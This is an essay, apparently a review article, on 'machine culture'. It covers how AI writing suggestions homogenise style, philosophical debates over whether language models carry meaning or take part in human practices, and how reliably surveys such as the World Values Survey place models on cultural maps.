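Many theories of cultural evolution explain change through three processes. People come up with new ways of doing things (variation), learn them from one another (transmission), and adopt some more than others (selection). Machines now have a part in all three, and researchers use the term "machine culture" for culture that machines mediate or generate.

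The board game Go is an example of variation. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with moves that experts found bizarre, and human players have since studied and adopted ideas from such programs. A later version learned only by playing against itself, without any human games, so its strategies can't have been a summary of human knowledge. Transmission happens when a language learner learns from a chatbot, instead of from a neighbour, how to refuse an invitation politely. Selection happens when a music service's recommendation program determines which of a thousand new songs most listeners hear.

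Printing affected transmission and, through publishers' choices, selection, but presses did not write new text. The concept of machine culture is broader than that of a cultural technology because it allows a machine to be a source of culture as well as a channel. It doesn't require the machine to belong to any group. Go players adopted the program's moves as they might adopt an idea from a book, and the program had no part in deciding what counts as good play among them.

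### What suggestions do to writing

If models help pass culture between people, using them should change what people do. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports a test of this with 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had spent their whole lives in their own country. Each wrote four short texts in English, about a favourite food, a favourite public figure, a favourite festival, and a request to a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 Indians and 29 Americans to write with suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Whenever these writers paused for a tenth of a second, the program requested a continuation of up to ten words, which they could accept with one key or ignore by typing on.

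The researchers turned every text into an embedding and compared Indian with American texts on the same topic. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. To find out whose writing had changed, they compared writers who had suggestions with writers from the other country who had none. Suggestions brought the Indians' writing closer to the Americans' unaided writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans' writing closer to the Indians' unaided writing by 0.12.

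They also trained a simple classifier to tell from the embedding whether an Indian or an American had written a text.

| Texts | Accuracy without suggestions (%) | Accuracy with suggestions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All four topics | 90.6 | 83.5 |
| Request for leave only | 82.9 | 60.0 |

The second row is more striking because a request for leave need not mention any food or festival that reveals the writer's background. For writers with suggestions, the classifier did little better than always guessing "Indian", which would have been right about 55% of the time. Corrected grammar doesn't explain the change, since suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

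The texts about Diwali illustrate such a change. One Indian who wrote without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, wrote of family gatherings, joy and warmth, which would suit almost any festival. People's choice of topic changed much less. The model's first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas, yet the share of Indians who wrote about Christmas was 12.5% without suggestions and 13.9% with them. Three Indians with suggestions named sushi as their favourite food and none without did, but three is too few to support a conclusion.

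The effects are real but small, and the evidence for their direction is weaker than the paper's title implies. The researchers obtained 2,784 similarity scores from just 53 unaided writers by pairing everyone with everyone. Their significance tests treated these overlapping pairs as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The Indians also took more of their text from the model than the Americans did (53% against 42%), so some of their larger shift may come from heavier use. Agarwal and colleagues regard this heavier use as part of the cultural effect. The experiment shows that suggestions change a text while someone is writing it, but the researchers did not follow the writers afterwards to see whether the change lasted without the suggestions, as a change in practice would have to.

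The experiment also provides evidence about the model itself. Beforehand, the researchers compared suggestions from their neutral prompt with those from a prompt that asked for American ones. GPT-4o gave Western suggestions with both prompts, but switched to Indian ones when the writer's own words supplied an Indian context. This uninstructed tendency fits the disposition reading, although the researchers observed it only in short English texts and context easily changed it.

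### When the catalogue does the research

In 2025, Shalizi compared fears that models would grow into uncontrollable intelligences to nightmares about library card catalogues going feral. The comparison works well when people use models to look things up. It fits the writing experiment less well, because a catalogue doesn't suggest a next phrase at every pause. A reader also can't ask a catalogue to explain itself or try again.

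New uses of models are even harder to reconcile with the view that they are cultural technologies. Developers now run models as agents, which plan a task, use software, check the results and keep working for hours or days. Models have also produced new results in science and proved mathematical theorems that nobody had proved before, so they can't have copied those proofs from their training text. Yiu and colleagues concluded in 2023 that language models are not innovators, but that is no longer true.

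Their own argument helps explain why. They wrote that nothing in the training of language models served to find out the truth, and contrasted these models with reinforcement learning systems, which act, observe what happens and adjust. Developers have since combined the two. In post-training on tasks with checkable answers, they reward the model for correct answers, even ones nobody has ever written down. An agent that runs a program and sees it crash also gets information that was not in any text. This contact with the world is narrow, but it provides the kind of feedback that Yiu and colleagues found missing.

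Defenders can reply by comparing models to markets instead of libraries. A market produces prices that no trader could have worked out, and a scientific discipline establishes results that no one member could, but neither is an agent with beliefs. Shalizi made this point in 2025, and added that he had no idea what comparable feats large models might achieve. Defenders can count a new proof as such a feat, since it draws on notation, lemmas and methods that mathematicians built up over centuries, and on a training process that engineers designed. Farrell and colleagues had hoped that models would reveal connections across fields that no single person could see. Farrell and Shalizi also argue that even a system close to general intelligence would rest on lossy summaries and have the blind spots that summaries bring.

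This is a good defence of the claim that models are cultural technologies, but it drops the idea that they only transmit culture, and it leaves open whether they are agents. Schoolteachers also pass on culture, simplify it and rely on formulas, and they are agents, so showing that a model does the work of a library doesn't show that it does nothing more. Shalizi's remark about thermostats now looks doubtful, because a coding agent that keeps revising a program until it passes its tests is correcting errors much as a thermostat does. A defender could reply that the goal belongs to the model, software and user together, not to the model alone.

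The view most clearly supports reading a model as a record, though one that people can question and recombine, unlike a box of old letters. It doesn't require models to have cultural dispositions, but it is compatible with them, and GPT-4o's preference for Christmas is a modest example. The view's proponents would reject the participant reading. In their account of the job application, the participants are the applicant and everyone who wrote letters before, and the applicant learns from those earlier writers through the model.

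## Can a model carry meaning without intentions or a community?

When a chatbot drafts a cover letter for a job applicant, the letter means something partly because earlier writers meant something by its phrases and partly because the applicant means something by sending it. Linguists, philosophers, literary scholars and sociologists disagree about whether the model adds any meaning of its own. Some critics hold that words have meaning only when someone uses them to tell someone something. Others hold that a culture exists in what a community does together, so a model would be outside it even if its words had meaning.

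### An octopus on the telegraph line

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two computational linguists, set out the argument from intention in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where the initials stand for natural language understanding. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the intentions that speakers use them to convey:

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*,

where *E* is the set of expressions in a language and *I* the set of communicative intents. The pair (*e*, *i*) belongs to *M* if a speaker can use *e* to convey *i*. "It's cold in here", for example, can go with the intent that someone should shut the window. To understand an expression is to recover the intent from the words. The argument then has three premises and a conclusion.

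1. Words have meaning only through their link to what speakers intend to convey, which usually concerns something outside language.
2. A model that trains only on text receives the words without the link.
3. Nobody can work out the link from the words alone.
4. A model that trains only on text therefore doesn't learn meaning.

If Geertz was right that culture consists of webs of meaning, such a model has the outward forms of a culture and nothing else.

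Bender and Koller support the third premise with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. O then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, O can't follow them, but it can send back something like "Cool idea, great job!", and A takes this as praise from someone who has understood. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from sticks. O can't help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

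This prediction has not held up for language models, since current assistants give sensible answers to questions like A's. Defenders can reply that the web contains far more about bears and sticks than B's messages did, so a model can answer well without understanding. But in the story, O's failure is supposed to show that it doesn't understand. If success would not have been evidence that O understands, the bear example adds no support, and the argument rests on the first premise alone.

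The second premise also fits current models less well than it fit those of 2020. Bender and Koller limited their claim to systems trained on form alone. Developers now train many models on pictures together with text, and on tasks with checkable answers, so the words have some links to things besides other words.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) explains why a reader, like the octopus's correspondent, finds meaning in a machine's text. It argues that people imagine a writer with beliefs and purposes whenever they read, even if they know nothing about the writer, and that they do the same with a model's text. If only the reader's side has meaning, the sense of being understood is an illusion. The paper calls a language model a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance) because it strings together pieces of language according to probabilities,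 "without any reference to meaning".

They argue in part that a model's text can't rest on any model of the world or of the reader's mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This inference is too quick. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The model never received a picture of the board, yet the researchers could read the positions of the pieces from its activations. When they altered those activations, its next moves changed to suit the altered board. An Othello board is much simpler than the world, but the experiment shows that learning to predict a sequence can produce a model of the situation the sequence comes from. It doesn't show that the program intended to tell anyone anything, so the part of their objection about intent still stands.

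### Meaning that nobody intended

Underwood (2021), in *Mapping the latent spaces of culture*, agreed that language models did not yet represent their own purposes, but rejected the premise that only intentional communication has meaning. As a literary historian, he is used to finding meaning in genres, nursery rhymes, folktale motifs and ruins, none of which had a single author with a clear purpose. If the premise were true, he wrote, historians would find little meaning in the past.

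One of his examples comes from artists who connected CLIP to image generators. When they added "Unreal Engine" to a prompt, the pictures took on a consistent, cartoonish style. Unreal Engine is software for making video games, and so many people had captioned pictures with its name that CLIP linked the name to the look, regardless of the dictionary meaning of "unreal". Artists could rely on this meaning even though nobody had set out to give it to the phrase.

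A defender of the first premise can answer that a folktale had many tellers, each of whom wanted to amuse or warn somebody, and that everyone who wrote a caption wanted to name the software. Underwood's cases show that a pattern can mean something no individual intended, but not that there would be meaning if nobody had ever intended anything. This reply considerably weakens the critics' case about language models, because people with intentions wrote most of the training text. If meaning can build up over many tellings, a model's output may have it as a ballad does.

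Leif Weatherby, a scholar of German literature, goes further in his book *Language Machines* (2025). He draws on the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who divided a sign into a signifier (the sound or written form) and a signified (the concept). The sound "sheep" has no natural connection to its concept, and French speakers use "mouton" instead. The concept also depends on the language. "Mouton" covers both the animal and its meat, while English has a separate word, "mutton", for the meat. "Sheep" and "mouton" therefore have different values, even when they refer to the same animal. Saussure concluded that a sign's value comes from how it differs from other signs.

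If he was right, a system that captures the relations among signs has captured what matters most in language, and reference to the world is secondary. Weatherby thinks models learn these relations by training on vast amounts of text. *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* quotes his complaint that people will do anything to deny "that AI is simply generating culture". In an interview with Robin Manley for the *Journal of the History of Ideas* blog, Weatherby said that Bender's appeal to the speaker's intent is a retreat. He calls such moves "remainder humanism", in which people concede that machines can do something but insist that humans do it better or more truly.

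The behavior of embeddings gives this some support. *Computation and its Connotations*, a review of Weatherby's book, points out that only the relations between the numbers word2vec assigns to different words matter, not the individual numbers. Two networks that start from different random numbers and train on the same text tend to learn the same relations. On the other hand, Kirschenbaum (2025), in *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines*, observes that Weatherby seems to have Indo-European languages in mind when discussing language in general, and that the book's examples come only from English and German. Weatherby also emphasizes that nobody can reliably tell a model's writing from a person's. That is evidence about the writing, not about who or what produced it, since a forged family letter may also be impossible to detect.

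*Computation and its Connotations* also raises an objection to Weatherby that doesn't depend on intent. Someone can train a parrot to say "That's red!" whenever it sees a red object, but the parrot doesn't understand "red", because it can't conclude that the object is coloured or that it isn't green. According to inferentialism, a theory developed by the philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, the meaning of a word lies mainly in the conclusions it supports. "Strange" and "queer" support nearly the same conclusions in most sentences but have very different associations, and a language model learns conclusions and associations without separating them. The reviewer suspects that training on reasoning has begun to separate them. Models that prove new theorems certainly far surpass the parrot. However, Sellars described the use of language as a game of giving and asking for reasons,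 in which other players can hold a speaker to what they have asserted.

Underwood's and Weatherby's arguments better support the claim that generated text has meaning than the claim that the model has a culture. Underwood describes language models as models of culture, useful because they represent styles and templates that people can study and remix. The culture still belongs to the people whose habits the model represents. Weatherby claims more, but Saussure held that no single speaker has the whole of a language, and that signs need a community to fix their values by use and general acceptance. A structuralist can therefore explain why readers find meaning in a generated sentence, since the sentence draws on a system they share. Readers find meaning in an anonymous ballad for the same reason, and this doesn't show that the songbook containing it has a culture.

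Unlike a songbook, a model produces new sentences, and it produces some more readily than others. That is a reason to look for cultural tendencies in it, but structuralism doesn't predict what they will be. Believers and atheists use the same signs, so a model could capture all the relations among those signs without producing either side's claims more readily.

### Following a rule

The objection that culture is practice owes much to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to write number series and is told to keep adding 2. He does it correctly up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher protests, the pupil insists that he went on in the same way. None of the examples he practised on rules out his reading of the rule.

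In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke made the puzzle sharper with an invented operation called "quus":

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Kripke's function quus gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their past answers don't settle whether they should answer 125 or 5 when asked for 68 + 57, and Kripke argued that no fact about their mind settles it either. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) explains that Kripke took Wittgenstein's solution to lie in public practice. On this view, 125 is right because people who add accept it and correct those who give another answer. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) similarly describes rules as models of the regularities in what people do, not the source of them.

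*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies this to language models, arguing that a machine can produce correct sums without following the rule of addition, because following it means taking part in a practice where others can judge and correct the performance. The argument can take the same form as the one about intent.

1. Taking part in a practice means following its rules, which is more than behaving as they require.
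2. Following a rule requires a group that treats some performances as mistakes and holds the performer to its standard.
3. A model's output fits the rules of human language, but no group stands in this relation to the model.
4. A model therefore takes part in no human practice.

Not all philosophers accept the second premise. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, who wrote a long commentary on Wittgenstein, rejected the communal reading and thought that a person alone on an island could follow a rule. If they were right, lacking a community would not be enough to show that a model can't carry meaning. But most of the argument about AI concerns the third premise.

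### Growing up among people

In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2024) asks how anybody gets into a group. He describes society as made of groups within groups, like the florets of a cauliflower. Members of a group share know-how that they can't fully write down. Chemists are therefore a group, while people with brown hair are only a set. Anyone can pretend to have brown hair, but it is difficult to pass as a chemist when questioned by one.

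Children acquire their first language and a moral code at home, which Collins calls primary socialisation. More specialised learning comes later, at school and at work. ChatGPT had no primary socialisation. Its developers socialised it "retrospectively", by correcting a system that was already fluent. Collins thinks that, as a result, it had never learned that truth matters to anyone, and this is why it made things up so readily. When he asked it who he was, it listed six books. One did not seem to exist, and two had titles altered from other people's books.

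The anecdote is from 2023, and a simpler explanation for the invented books is that pretraining favours likely continuations, whether or not they are true. Collins's own earlier research also narrows his objection. He has long argued that people can become fluent in a group's way of thinking just by talking with its members for long enough, without doing what they do. In tests where such people pretend to belong to the group, its members can't tell them from real members. If language contains that much of a group's practice, lacking a body doesn't by itself prevent a model from becoming fluent too.

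But published text is only part of a group's language. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) returns to a 2014 study in which gravitational-wave physicists explained how they chose to ignore a fringe paper. The physicists relied largely on what they had picked up in conversation with other specialists. The literature a model trains on includes the fringe paper but little of that conversation. Collins accepts, though, that systems able to understand speech and recognise objects might one day acquire something equivalent to primary socialisation.

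Schmer-Galunder, who holds that values arise from social practice, gives examples of behaviour that would mislead an observer. At the Balinese cockfights that Geertz described, two owners may bet equal sums at even odds although one bird is plainly weaker, and a man may stake a large part of his yearly income. The men are supporting allies and saving face, but anyone inferring their values from the bets alone would think they cared little about money. Similarly, a gift creates a duty to give something back, but only after some time, and repaying it immediately turns it into a sale. An undated list of who gave what to whom would look the same in both cases. She concludes that a system trained on abstracted data inherits a "flattened image" of a culture.

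Her examples are a strong argument against inferring values from purchases, clicks or ratings, but a weaker one against learning them from text, because people also write about why they bet and what they owe in return for a gift. A model trained on Geertz's essay can explain the cockfight as he did, even though it has no social standing at stake.

### Are the people who rate answers a community?

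If belonging to a practice depends on correction, post-training might provide a way in. In a common form of preference optimization, the model that stands in for the raters gives each answer a score, *r*, and the scores predict which of two answers a rater will prefer:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))).

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is about 73%. Suppose that when users mention a parent's death, raters prefer answers that begin with condolences over ones that begin with advice about the estate. The assistant will learn to offer condolences first, even in conversations no rater has seen. People have judged some responses better than others and the learner has changed as a result, which could also describe much of how parents teach manners.

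*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) defends a similar idea using artificial agents that began without a shared language and developed signals through reinforcement learning. The agents came to use a particular token regularly to report their own state. The paper argues that the reward for succeeding at the task supplies the practice Wittgenstein required. It adds that whether the agents follow a rule or merely accord with one depends on one's philosophical commitments, and that "the structural facts are the same either way".

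Some of the structural facts about an assistant and its raters, though, differ from those of a human practice. The formula records which answer a rater chose but not why, so a rater who rejected the advice as cold has the same effect as one who rejected it as too long. Correction also goes only from the raters to the assistant. A teenager whose grandmother scolds him for his manners can object that her standards are out of date, and if enough teenagers win this argument, manners change. An assistant can write the same objection, but the raters don't have to answer it. The assistant also has nothing to lose by being rude, whereas a rude teenager may stop getting invitations.

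Critics say that a model has no standing or stake in the community that corrects it. A footnote in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* suggests asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. A Canadian tribunal decided such a case in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible and awarded the customer damages. The chatbot's words had practical and legal consequences because the customer relied on them, but the airline was accountable for them.

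Some of these differences result from developers' choices. Weatherby told Manley that learning in dialogue is central to human language, and he traced its absence from today's models to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to deny the Holocaust within hours of its release. A model would be much harder to exclude from the community if it kept learning from one stable group and the group took its objections seriously. The group would still have to hold it accountable for what it did, which no training method can guarantee.

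### Habits without membership

In *Machine Habitus* (2022), the sociologist Massimo Airoldi proposes a middle position between calling a model a member of a culture and calling it a mere store of text. "Habitus" is Bourdieu's term for the lasting dispositions, such as a taste in music or a sense of when to speak, that people acquire from the conditions they live in. A man of honour draws on his habitus when he responds fittingly to an insult. He doesn't consult a rule, and he need not intend to express his culture.

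Airoldi argues that machine learning systems acquire something comparable from data, because the data are traces of what people have done. The systems then influence people, as when a music service that has learned from its listeners' habits steers what they hear next. He treats training as a form of socialisation and distinguishes its results from the assumptions that engineers build into a system directly.

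This account requires neither communicative intent nor membership in a community, so it avoids both objections. But the comparison with Bourdieu raises a difficulty. A person's habitus comes from a particular position in society and resembles that of others who grew up in similar conditions. A program that learns to recommend songs from the choices of one service's customers has at least learned from a definite population. A large language model has learned from people in many different positions, landlords and tenants included, so it is hard to tell whose position its habits would reflect.

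Linguistic anthropologists, who study how people use language in particular settings, have recently begun to look at what models do in conversation. *Language machines* (Lamoureaux, Castelle and Weichselbraun, 2026) traces how the field came to neglect such technologies and calls on it to study them as part of social life. *Toward Cultural Interpretability* (Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan, 2024) uses the anthropologist Dell Hymes's idea of "communicative competence", the ability to speak in a way that suits the culture and the occasion, to examine a widely read 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

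When Roose asked for the chatbot's internal code name, it apologised and declined, explaining that the name was confidential. In the theory of politeness that Jones and colleagues use, people expect a question to get an answer, so someone who refuses should soften the refusal with an apology or an excuse, and the chatbot gave both. When it later asked Roose what he thought about being human, he ignored the question and asked another. Some readers criticised him for being inconsiderate to it.

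Jones and colleagues argue that the parties to a conversation build meaning together, and that a model can be an active partner in this without intentions or any other inner state. Bender, Gebru and colleagues attributed the same kind of experience to an illusion in the reader. The transcript can't settle this disagreement, because it is about what meaning is. The chatbot did follow a familiar American convention in handling a refusal, although Roose had not asked it to be polite. Microsoft may have done so. But this is a single conversation, famous because it went wrong. The chatbot later declared its love for Roose and would not change the subject, which most people would consider poor communicative competence.

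### Which readings the arguments defeat

None of these arguments rules out reading a model as a record, because that reading doesn't require the model to understand anything or belong to a community. Underwood and Weatherby strengthen this reading by showing how patterns of text can have meaning beyond what any one writer intended.

The argument from intent doesn't rule out the disposition reading either, because a model's tendency to apologise before refusing can fit a culture's norms whether or not the model understands them. But if the argument's first premise is true, the participant reading fails, because nobody can make a promise or a claim without meaning something by it.

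The argument from practice rules out the participant reading on different grounds, at least for models that users can't hold to anything and whose objections nobody has to answer. It doesn't require us to know what goes on inside the models, but it depends on the communal view of rules, which Baker and Hacker rejected. Schmer-Galunder's argument leaves open the possibility that models have cultural dispositions, but it rules out the usual shortcut of inferring them from matching answers, because a model and a group of people can give the same answers without having the same values.

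## Where do models fall on surveys of human values, and how reliable are the results?

Most researchers who look for values in models start from survey answers, even though a model that gives the same answers as a group of people doesn't necessarily share their values. They often report the result as a point on a map of the world's cultures.

### Ten questions and two axes

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built the best-known map from the World Values Survey. Its teams interview representative samples face to face and ask roughly 250 questions, according to the Institute for Futures Studies in *World Values Survey*. The map uses ten of these questions. Respondents say how happy they are, whether most people can be trusted, whether more respect for authority would be good, whether they have signed a petition, how important God is in their lives, how proud they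 are of their nationality, and how justifiable they consider homosexuality and abortion. They also choose two of four aims for their country, such as keeping order or protecting free speech, and up to five qualities children should learn at home, such as obedience or independence.

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the map from 393,536 people's responses so that they could place models on it. Because the questions have different scales, they first standardised each answer:

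*z* = (answer − mean answer) / standard deviation.

*Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) reports a mean of 7.67 and a standard deviation of 3.06 for the importance of God in its survey data. An answer of 4 therefore becomes −1.20, or 1.2 standard deviations below the average respondent.

The next step is principal component analysis, which finds patterns in how answers vary together. For example, people who rate God as very important also tend to disapprove of abortion. The analysis gives each question a weight *w* and adds up the weighted answers:

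score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*z*₁₀.

It chooses the weights that make the scores differ as much as possible between respondents, and then a second set of weights that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation. Tao and colleagues rotated the two sets so that each drew mainly on a few of the questions. They averaged the scores within each country and rescaled them to match the published map:

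*x* = 1.81 × first score + 0.38 and *y* = 1.61 × second score − 0.01.

The horizontal axis of the World Values Survey's cultural map runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress tolerance, participation and quality of life. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion, authority and national pride, to secular-rational ones. *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) reports that countries have largely kept their positions relative to one another since the early 1980s, while many have moved towards the upper right.

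The two axes account for 39% of the variation in individual answers. They account for more of the variation in country averages, because averaging removes the differences between people in the same country. But the map still leaves out enough that two countries at the same point can have different average answers to several of the ten questions.

To place a model, researchers ask it the same questions and apply the same standardisation, weights and rescaling to its answers. The model then appears on the map like another country, although a country's point averages the answers of people who disagree. In Daryani and colleagues' data, for instance, answers on homosexuality have a mean of 3.58 and a standard deviation of 3.21. A model that always answers 10 scores 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, and a country could match that only if nearly everyone in it also answered 10.

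### The first placements

Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, among 107 countries and territories. They told each model that it was "an average human being responding to the following survey question". For all but GPT-3, they repeated the questions with nine variants of this instruction, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen", and averaged the results.

All five models leaned towards self-expression and were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan, while GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden. The models differed more on the secular axis and showed no trend over time. Telling them to answer as someone from a named country brought most of them closer to most countries, but that tests a different ability.

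*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared models with people on psychological measures as well as survey questions. On cognitive tasks, the models most resembled people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. The resemblance fell steeply for populations further from these societies, with a correlation of −0.70. But the models' answers to psychological measures were also an outlier among human populations, so the population nearest to a model can still be far from it. GPT-4, for example, was 0.86 units from Australia, over four times as far as GPT-4o was from Finland.

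Tao and colleagues acknowledged that ten near-synonyms were not a full test of wording. The evidence also came almost entirely from American models, as *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) points out.

### Twelve models and thirty prompts

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the exercise with twelve models, including several from China, one from France, and AceGPT, a Saudi-Chinese model trained further on Arabic text. They used the 88 countries with complete data on all ten questions and ran the component analysis on country averages. Tao and colleagues had used individual answers, so the units in the two studies are only roughly comparable.

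They wrote thirty versions of the instruction, ten in each of three tones. They took the standard tone from the earlier study. The friendly versions added phrases such as "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and the combative ones told the model to answer "directly and decisively". To measure random variation, they also asked each model each question ten times with the same prompt but a different seed, the number that determines a program's random choices as it generates text.

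For each pair of a model and a question, they then computed a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (seed variation + prompt variation) / variation between models.

Suppose a model's answers to one question have a standard deviation of 0.2 between seeds and 0.7 between prompts, while the average answers of the twelve models have a standard deviation of 0.6. The ratio is (0.2 + 0.7) / 0.6 = 1.5. Because the ratio is above 1, the noise in the model's answers exceeds the differences between models, and asking the question once would not reliably distinguish this model from a typical one.

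| Model | Survival to self-expression (*x*) | Traditional to secular (*y*) | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
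| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | no position | no position | 4 of 8 |
| AceGPT-7B | no position | no position | 4 of 9 |

All ten models with a position on the map, including the four Chinese models, are in its self-expressive half. On the traditional-secular axis, they range from clearly traditional to more secular than the researchers' chart could show.

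The remaining two models have no position because they refused to answer some questions. Llama3.1-8B did not rate homosexuality or abortion under any of the thirty prompts, and AceGPT did not answer the question about national pride. These refusals are not random, because developers train models to be careful with contested topics, and countries differ most on those topics. Nguyen and Ahmad at first tried to avoid one of AceGPT's refusals by asking about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, but the answers were much noisier, with a median ratio of 1.45 against 0.95 for the original wording.

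Of the 117 pairs with a usable ratio, 49 were above 1 and 14 were above 2. The highest ratio was 5.56, for AceGPT on abortion. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units, more than half the distance from Finland to Jordan, while Qwen2.5-3B moved by no more than 0.11. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone moved models further towards self-expression and secular values. The tones differ in more than politeness, since many of the non-standard prompts ask for an honest or frank answer, which might make a model's answers less guarded.

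Most of these models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the models the researchers ran themselves have at most eight billion parameters. Current leading models could be less noisy, though size alone doesn't guarantee this, since GPT-4o was noisier than the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

### What the ratio can and can't detect

The denominator of Nguyen and Ahmad's ratio, which they call "cultural signal", is only the spread among the models they chose. With the noise of 0.9 from the example above, a varied panel with a spread of 1.8 would give a ratio of 0.5, and a panel of similar models with a spread of 0.3 would give a ratio of 3, even though the model's own answers were equally steady in both cases. If all twelve models had absorbed the same culture, they would hardly differ, and their ratios would be enormous. The ratio measures how well a question distinguishes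 these models from each other, but it can't be used to tell whether the models as a group differ from Jordanians, because it doesn't include the spread among countries.

Wide disagreement among models can also hide how much one model's answers vary. On homosexuality, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its first one under 25 of the 29 other prompts, but its ratio was only 0.57 because the twelve models disagreed so much with one another.

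The count of 49 pairs of model and question in which noise exceeds the spread between models is probably too high, because it adds seed and prompt variation together. If the two are independent, their combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is smaller than their sum. GPT-4o-mini's answers on national pride varied by 0.32 between seeds and 0.51 between prompts, against a spread of 0.70 between models. Adding the two gives 1.18 times the spread, but combining them as independent sources gives 0.86 times. Several other pairs would also drop below 1.

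The ratio also describes a single answer, while a position on the map is the average of ten. Averaging removes much of the random variation, so a model's position can be steadier than its ratios suggest. But it doesn't remove the effect of anything all ten prompts share, such as their tone. Using only friendly prompts would have produced a steady average in a different place.

### Three assumptions behind the surveys

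In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined three assumptions that researchers make when they describe a model's culture from a survey. They tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Khan and colleagues tested models for stability, meaning that a model's answers stay much the same when the form of a question changes but its meaning doesn't. They took 180 questions from a collection of international opinion polls and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answers of 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114, and changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that.

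They also tested stability without asking about values directly. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and the five models judged 600 pairs. Asking for reasons before the rating strongly affected the choice between long-term and short-term orientation (0.770 by the researchers' measure) but had almost no effect on attitudes to hierarchy (0.015). Ratings also changed when the prompt described the judge as a career coach or a job applicant instead of a hiring manager.

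Some of these changes are more substantial than reordering the options. A coach and a manager may want different things from a letter, and people judge differently when they have to give reasons. People are also sensitive to survey format, but Khan and colleagues didn't test their human respondents with the same variations. They found that format can affect a model more than nationality affects a country's average answer, but we can't conclude from this that models are less steady than individual people.

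Extrapolability is the assumption that agreement with a culture on a few matters predicts agreement on others. To test this, Khan and colleagues used social psychologist Geert Hofstede's 24-question survey, which scores countries on six dimensions. They divided 65 countries among the five models, and each model answered on behalf of its 13 countries. They then clustered the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, and again for every smaller subset. They compared the groupings using an index that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for a match no better than chance.

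With only one or two dimensions, the match was close to chance. It rose above 0.8 when most of the dimensions were included, partly because the selection then contained nearly the same data as the full set. The same was true of the human survey data, so the problem isn't specific to models. This is a reason to distrust any description of a model's or a country's culture that relies on a few scores, including the map, which has only two dimensions.

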